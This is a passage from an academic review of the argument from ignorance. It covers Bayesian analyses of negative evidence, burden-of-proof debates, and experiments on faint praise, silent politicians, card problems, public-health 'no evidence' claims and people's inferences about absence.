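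The Bayesian account gives a different answer in some cases. Suppose a list of 20 tournaments is missing one winner, and Poland has won either once or never. If the blank is equally likely to fall on any year, a Polish win would be missing from the list only one time in 20. Poland's absence therefore multiplies the odds that it never won by 20, which would raise a prior of 0.5 to about 0.95. If 15 winners were missing, the same absence would multiply the odds by only 1.33. The strength of the argument depends on how likely the gap is to hide a Polish win. Knowing that there is a gap does not establish that probability, although the kind of gap may be a useful clue.

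### The burden of proof

Another explanation of the ghost argument's fault is about how the believer debates. A believer who answers a challenge by saying that nobody has disproven ghosts seems to shift the burden of proof to the sceptic. According to Hahn and colleagues, several authors, including Copi and Cohen, want to use the term "argument from ignorance" only for such cases.

Hahn and colleagues reply that this labels the weak arguments without explaining why they are weak. Suppose a drug company answers a challenge by citing ten thorough trials that found no side effects. The company has met its burden of proof because the lack of side effects is a good reason to think the drug is safe. The ghost believer also cites a lack of evidence. A critic who accuses him of shifting the burden must already have decided that his evidence is not a good reason, so the accusation "doesn't explain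 an argument's weakness, it presupposes it".

This is persuasive about the strength of arguments, but an arguer can also behave badly with good evidence. A company with excellent trial results would break a rule of discussion if it refused to show them and demanded that its critics prove the drug dangerous. The ghost believer would break no rule if he accepted the burden of proof and offered the lack of disproof as his best reason, but his argument would still be weak. Hahn and Oaksford therefore keep a place for rules of conduct, because silencing an opponent, for example, may prevent people from hearing the best argument.

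In separate work from 2007, Hahn and Oaksford argued that philosophers had borrowed the burden of proof too hastily from law. A court has to reach a decision, so it needs a threshold such as "beyond reasonable doubt". In other discussions, people often want only to raise or lower a degree of belief, and it may not matter whether the result passes any threshold. A juror who thinks guilt 80 per cent likely should probably vote to acquit, but the acquittal gives the juror no reason to think guilt less likely.

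Walton and Macagno (2010), in *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation*, defend the comparison with law. They borrow an example from the American legal scholar John Wigmore, in which A wants M to invest in A's property and B wants M not to. If A fails to persuade M, B wins without having to argue. They call A's burden global because it lasts for the whole discussion and sets what A must prove and to what standard. A local burden applies to a particular claim and can shift between the parties as they argue. Walton and Macagno hold that both kinds are needed to analyse fallacies such as the argument from ignorance.

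Wigmore's example shows that burdens of proof exist outside the courtroom. But M is deciding whether to invest money, and "don't invest unless persuaded" is a rule for that decision. M can't use it to work out how likely the property is to make a profit. If A offers no figures, M might reasonably infer that the figures are bad, because an owner with good ones would probably have shown them. That inference depends on P(N), and M could draw it whoever had the burden of proof.

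### Arguments about what to do

*There is More to an Argumentum Ad Ignorantiam than Epistemic Considerations* objects more broadly that an account based only on knowledge and evidence cannot explain every sound argument from ignorance. It presents some that are sound even though one cannot assume that the truth would be known. Its themes include the presumption of innocence and the practical reasoning behind treating a gun as loaded.

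Andone and Lomelí Hernández (2022), in *On Arguments from Ignorance in Policy-Making*, note that many European policy-makers used arguments from ignorance to justify a course of action when vital scientific information was missing. One argument they discuss is that schools should stay open during the COVID-19 pandemic because there was no evidence that children could catch the virus.

The argument concludes that schools should stay open, so it depends on how bad infections and closures would be, as well as on the probability that children can be infected. Hahn and Oaksford already use decision theory, which weighs the probability of each outcome against how good or bad it would be, to analyse slippery slope arguments. The same method would explain the gun example, since even a 1 per cent chance that the gun is loaded is a good reason not to point it at anyone. If few researchers had tested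 children, the missing evidence would hardly change the probability that children could catch the virus. Someone who feared infection more than closure could cite the same lack of evidence as a reason to shut the schools.

These cases show that the formulas for belief do not cover everything people call an argument from ignorance. Adding harms and benefits accounts for many of the remaining cases, though perhaps not all. The presumption of innocence, for instance, may rest partly on what a state owes to people it accuses, which is hard to express as a harm or benefit.

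### What "fallacy" can still mean

Hahn and colleagues conclude that whether an argument from negative evidence is fallacious depends on the probabilities involved, not its logical structure. Their conclusion suggests that a fallacy is simply a weak argument, but relying on weak evidence need not involve any mistake. For example, someone who raises the probability of ghosts from 0.001 to 0.00101 because nobody has disproven them has reasoned correctly from the numbers above.

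Some readers of Hahn and Oaksford's work have proposed that people commit the error when they treat evidence as stronger than it is. The ghost believer does this by announcing that ghosts exist, and so does a company that declares its drug certainly safe after one trial that would have missed most toxic drugs. The proposal would also explain the word "simply" in Copi and Cohen's definition. A person who believes something simply because nobody has disproved it ignores how likely a disproof was to appear. That person may still be right by luck. For example, a traveller may correctly infer from the timetable that the train does not stop at Hatfield, but would have inferred the same from a poster that named only two of its stops.

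The proposal has a limit, because people can disagree about how strong the evidence is. A believer may sincerely think that if there were no ghosts, somebody would almost certainly have proven it by now. Given that assumption, Bayes' theorem supports a large increase in his belief in ghosts. A critic who calls his argument a fallacy would have to show that the assumption is unreasonable, which requires facts about what a search for ghosts could find.

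## 2009 to 2025: later tests of how people reason from absence

Unlike the 2004 and 2005 experimenters, Harris and colleagues asked participants how probable they thought the evidence was. They also chose a case in which Bayes' theorem seems to predict the wrong result.

### Faint praise

Suppose a mathematics teacher writes a reference for James, who wants to study mathematics at university, and mentions only that he is punctual. Most readers will think less of James, although punctuality is a good quality. This looks like a problem for the Bayesian account, because evidence that is more probable if a hypothesis is true than if it is false can never make the hypothesis less probable.

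Harris and colleagues argue that the reader responds to what the teacher left out. The philosopher Paul Grice observed that we expect speakers to be as informative as the conversation requires. The teacher knows how good James is at mathematics and would presumably want to mention it if he were good. In the three-response treatment from 2005, the omission is a "no report", and it should count against James if its probability, P(N), is higher for a weak candidate than for a strong one.

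Suppose, using invented numbers, that the teacher would not mention James's ability 20 per cent of the time if he is able and 50 per cent of the time if he is not, since teachers dislike criticising their own students. The likelihood ratio is 0.4, so the omission lowers the probability that James is able from a prior of 0.6 to 0.375. A tutor who barely knows James might not mention his ability 85 per cent of the time if he is able and 90 per cent if he is not, in which case the omission lowers the probability only to 0.59.

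In the experiment, 95 Cardiff undergraduates read James's application and rated from 0 to 100 whether Newcastle University should accept him. They then read a reference and rated him again. One group read a reference from his mathematics teacher that said only that he was punctual and "always did his best to look smart". A second group read the same words from a personal tutor who met James once a term. The third group first read strong praise of his mathematical ability from the teacher, gave a new rating, and then read the remark about punctuality and appearance.

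The weak praise significantly lowered ratings when it came alone from the teacher. It had no reliable effect when it came from the tutor, and it raised ratings when it followed the strong praise. This last result counts against simpler rules that people might use instead of Bayes' theorem. If people averaged new information with their existing opinion, the weak praise should have lowered ratings most after the strong praise, when the mean rating was 77.5, compared with 58.4 among those about to read the teacher's weak praise alone. A rule that always added the same amount for punctuality could not explain why the remark lowered James's ratings in one case and raised them in the other.

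The result for the tutor is less secure because the difference between teacher and tutor was significant only on a one-tailed test, which can detect a difference in just the predicted direction.

After giving their ratings, participants estimated how likely the referee was to describe James as an intelligent and resourceful mathematician, to deny it, or to leave it out. They did this first supposing that he was one, then supposing that he was not. Of the 62 people who had read only the weak praise and answered these questions, 58 gave probabilities implying that the omission should count against him. The other four did not lower their ratings, as the model predicts, but four people are too few to show much. About half of the 62 had read the tutor's reference, so most of the tutor group gave probabilities that implied some drop, though they may have expected only a small drop.

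Harris and colleagues used each participant's probabilities to predict that participant's rating. The correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.43, so the predictions accounted for about 18 per cent of the variance. The test was demanding because the model had no adjustable parameters and the researchers did not average across people. But the predictions presumably took each participant's first rating as the prior, so part of the correlation may only show that people who liked James at the start still liked him at the end. Participants also gave the probabilities last, so they could have made them fit their ratings.

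The two hypotheses also differed, since the probabilities concerned whether James was an intelligent and resourceful mathematician and the ratings concerned whether the university should accept him. Harris and colleagues therefore offer the correlation only as an indication of the model's potential, not as direct evidence for it.

### Politicians who ignore a question

Young and colleagues tried to explain where people get such probabilities. In their model, a source wants an audience to believe something but may be reluctant to say anything false. A source who believes it will say it. One who believes the opposite will lie if accuracy matters little and keep quiet if it matters a lot. So if a finance minister will not say whether the government's policy worked, it probably didn't. Silence from a politician who knows nothing about the policy is weaker evidence, because ignorance could also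 explain it.

In the first study, 325 British participants each read eight dialogues about a fictional country that had reformed its taxes. In each, either the finance minister or a junior member of parliament from outside the finance department ignored a question about the results. The question came either in Parliament, where lying was illegal, or from a journalist in the street. The question was either whether the policy had improved the nation's wealth or whether it had worsened the nation's debt. Participants rated, from 0 to 100, what someone who heard about the exchange should believe about the reforms.

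A separate group of 49 people, who did not know that the politician had stayed silent, estimated how biased and well informed each politician would be, how much accuracy would matter to them, and how likely the reforms were to have succeeded. The model turned these estimates into predictions, which explained 98 per cent of the variance in the eight condition means and typically missed by less than two percentage points. Because the estimates came from other people, the participants could not have adjusted them to fit their own ratings.

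However, condition means are much easier to fit than individual judgements, because each mean combines hundreds of ratings and most differences between people cancel out. The model could have fitted the means well without describing any participant, for example if half had ignored the silence and the other half had reacted twice as strongly as it predicts. There were also only eight means to explain. A rough rule that silence counts against whatever the politician would like to claim, and counts for more when the politician is well informed, might have fitted them nearly as well. The 98 per cent here and the 18 per cent for faint praise are therefore not comparable.

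Young and colleagues also found no significant difference between the predicted and observed patterns. Concluding from this that the patterns match is itself an argument from a negative result, and its strength depends on how likely the test was to detect a difference with only 49 people in one group.

Their second study, which they ran before the first, gave more mixed results. In its scenario, Keith kept quiet when someone asked whether his colleague Carl had committed an offence at work, such as embezzling money. The ratings followed the model when Keith was Carl's friend, but not when he was Carl's enemy. Under the model, an enemy's silence should have suggested innocence most strongly if he worked with Carl every day, or if the question came at an official enquiry. Participants instead drew the stronger conclusion when he rarely saw Carl and when the question came at a party. A programming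 error ejected participants at random, which left 939 of an expected 1,696 ratings.

Random data loss makes results less precise, but it does not easily explain two trends opposite to those predicted. Young and colleagues suggest that participants expected even an enemy to avoid getting a colleague into trouble. They had not yet found a version of the model that included this motive and reproduced the results.

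### When present and absent evidence conflict

People in these studies had little evidence to weigh besides the silence. *Missing the dog that failed to bark in the nighttime* (Cherubini, Rusconi and colleagues, 2013) set absent evidence against present evidence. The title refers to a Sherlock Holmes story in which a police inspector overlooks the fact that a dog did not bark at an intruder.

In this experiment, 126 students in Milan each solved 18 problems about two decks of 100 cards. A table showed how many cards in each deck carried each letter. The experimenter had supposedly picked a deck at random and drawn one card, and the students learned which letters were on it and which were not. They then said which deck the card had more probably come from, or that the two were equally likely. In one problem, the card had B, C and D but not F or G.

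| | B | C | D | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the drawn card | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Cards with this letter in deck 1 | 85 | 80 | 95 | 95 | 96 |
| Cards with this letter in deck 2 | 4 | 44 | 30 | 10 | 10 |

The letters on the card are about 122 times more probable if the card came from deck 1. But the absence of F and G is 405 times more probable if the card came from deck 2 (0.9 × 0.9 against 0.05 × 0.04). Together, the present and absent letters favour deck 2 by 405/122, or about 3.3 to 1, which makes it 77 per cent likely that the card came from deck 2.

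In every problem, the present letters favoured one deck and the absent letters favoured the other. When the present letters favoured the right deck, 62 to 69 per cent of answers were correct, depending on how many letters of each kind there were. When the absent letters favoured it, only 26 to 29 per cent were correct, which is worse than guessing among the three options. In those problems, 54 to 60 per cent of answers named the deck that the present letters favoured.

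Cherubini and colleagues told a third of the students how many cards had each letter, a third how many lacked it, and a third both. The groups' choices did not differ appreciably, which suggests that the students had not simply failed to work out how many cards lacked each letter.

On the Bayesian account, an absent letter should count for as much as a present one with the same likelihood ratio, so these students were reasoning badly. But the results are compatible with those on faint praise and silent politicians if people use absent evidence but give it too little weight. Even a mild bias of this kind would show up in the card problems, because the two sets of letters nearly balance. Someone who gave the absent letters three-quarters of their proper weight, by raising 405 to the power of 0.75, would think they favoured deck 2 by only 90 to 1, and would choose deck 1. With the same discount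 in the invented example about James, faint praise would still lower the probability that he is able, as it should, but to 0.43 instead of 0.375.

In two of Cherubini and colleagues' three groups, students chose the deck favoured by the absent letters less often when those letters were more informative. This seems to be a more serious failure, but the students may just have been following the present letters, which were also highly informative whenever the absent letters were.

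Familiarity probably matters as well. Someone reading a reference knows what teachers usually write, but the students had to combine up to ten unfamiliar numbers. Cherubini and colleagues say more research is needed to find out how far the bias extends beyond abstract tasks. They cite a 1981 study by Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, in which physicians in a real clinic did not significantly underestimate the value of absent symptoms. Those physicians may have relied on other symptoms that tended to be present when the absent ones were missing.

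Hsu, Horng and colleagues (2017), in *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, looked at whether people notice how surprising an absence is. Something that has not happened so far may be impossible, or it may be possible but not have happened yet. If a possible event would happen half the time, ten misses in a row would have a probability of about 0.001, so they would be strong evidence that the event is impossible. If it would happen only one time in 50, ten misses would have a probability of about 0.82 and show very little. In two experiments, people's judgements about whether an absence was a coincidence or part of a pattern fitted a simple Bayesian model of this kind. This favours the view that people underweight absent evidence over the view that they ignore it.

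### Turkish and English speakers

The large Turkish and English experiments offer less evidence about negative arguments than they first seem to. *A study of argumentation in Turkish within a Bayesian reasoning framework*, the dissertation that repeated the 2005 experiment, reports no main effect of polarity in any of its three experiments. In the second experiment, more intelligent participants were less inclined to accept negative arguments, but overall only the source's reliability had a significant effect.

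The model can accommodate the lack of a polarity effect in the replication, but polarity was the only factor in the 2005 design specific to negative arguments. The replication therefore shows mainly that people are persuaded by good sources and keep some of their earlier opinion.

Karaslaan and colleagues compared 114 Turkish students with 100 English speakers from Britain and the United States. On a scale from 0.5 to 1, the English speakers gave positive arguments a mean rating of 0.733 and negative ones 0.698, a significant difference. The Turkish students rated the two types almost equally, at 0.682 and 0.679.

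Karaslaan and colleagues liken their negative arguments to the argument from ignorance, but these arguments rest on testimony for a negative claim, as the 2005 privatisation arguments may have done. A speaker cites a source, such as a professor, who has given an opinion on whether cloning is a threat. In the printed negative example, the professor calls cloning dangerous, although the speaker cites him to show that it isn't a threat. This may be a misprint, but if participants read the same text, it would have made the negative argument less convincing.

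Karaslaan and colleagues also assume that a rating of 0, "not convinced at all", corresponds to a probability of 0.5, because the listener in each dialogue already leans towards the conclusion. This converts the puzzlingly low mean of 3.21 for unreliable sources in 2005 to 0.66. But the scale then cannot record an argument so bad that it turns the listener against the conclusion.

Karaslaan and colleagues' model explained on average 73 per cent of the variance in each Turkish participant's ratings and 70 per cent in each English speaker's. The 18 per cent for faint praise is also a figure for individuals, but it is not comparable with these because Karaslaan and colleagues fitted 11 parameters to each person's 36 ratings, whereas Harris and colleagues' model had no adjustable parameters.

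### "No evidence" in public health

Cummings (2015), in *The Use of “No Evidence” Statements in Public Health*, tested arguments much closer to the textbook kind. She gave 879 people eight short scenarios, half of them real and half invented, in which someone reports finding no evidence for a claim, usually that something is harmful. The scenarios varied in how complete the available knowledge was and how thoroughly someone had searched it. In one, a committee of experts reviews trials of an asthma drug on several thousand people. In another, many studies have examined a food additive over 40 years of use, but the scientist who vouches for it on television has read little of this research. The table shows how many people accepted the conclusion.

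| Knowledge available | Search | Invented scenario | Real scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Thorough | 68.4% | 71.4% |
| Complete | Limited | 33% | 17.6% |
| Incomplete | Thorough | 16.6% | 25.3% |
| Incomplete | Limited | 10.3% | 20% |

The first set of percentages appears to come from invented scenarios, though Cummings does not label it that way. People clearly preferred the arguments that met both conditions. The order of the others differs between the columns, perhaps because each scenario had its own topic. The real scenarios included genetically modified food, swine flu vaccination and BSE, and many participants would already have had opinions on these.

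Acceptance fell sharply when even one condition failed. Cummings attributes this to people's trouble with double negatives, as in "no evidence that the drug is unsafe". But that phrase comes from the asthma scenario, where most people accepted the conclusion.

The sharp fall may reflect good reasoning. A search finds evidence only if the evidence is available and the searcher notices it, so its sensitivity is the product of two probabilities. The sensitivity is 0.81 if both are 0.9, but 0.27 if one of them drops to 0.3. Cummings does not report participants' estimates of these probabilities, so her results cannot confirm this explanation.

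### Knowing what you would have noticed

Cummings told her participants how thorough each search had been. When people rely on their own senses or memory, they have to judge this for themselves. Mazor (2025), in *Inference about Absence as a Window into the Mental Self-Model*, argues that inferring absence therefore requires knowing how well one can detect things. His example is a shopper looking for a durian, a very strong-smelling fruit. The shopper smells nothing, wonders whether their nose is working, and sniffs a mandarin to check. Smelling the mandarin doesn't show whether the shop sells durians, but it makes the shopper more confident that none are nearby. In Oaksford and Hahn's terms, the shopper has raised their estimate of the test's sensitivity.

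People can underestimate how likely they are to notice something if it is there. An upside-down or mirrored letter, such as an inverted N, stands out immediately among ordinary Ns. But when there is no inverted N, people search slowly through the letters before saying so. Mazor suggests that they do not realize an inverted N would have caught their eye, so they keep searching when a quick glance would have been enough.

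Mazor also describes experiments by Strack, Förster and Werth (2005) that varied this kind of belief directly. They led one group of participants to believe that common words are easier to remember than rare ones, and another group to believe the opposite. In a later memory test, the first group was more likely to judge common words to be new, presumably because they thought they would have remembered them. The second group showed the opposite pattern. This manipulation targeted people's beliefs about their chance of detecting something that was there, rather than the reliability of a source as in the other 2005 experiment, and it changed what they inferred from finding nothing.
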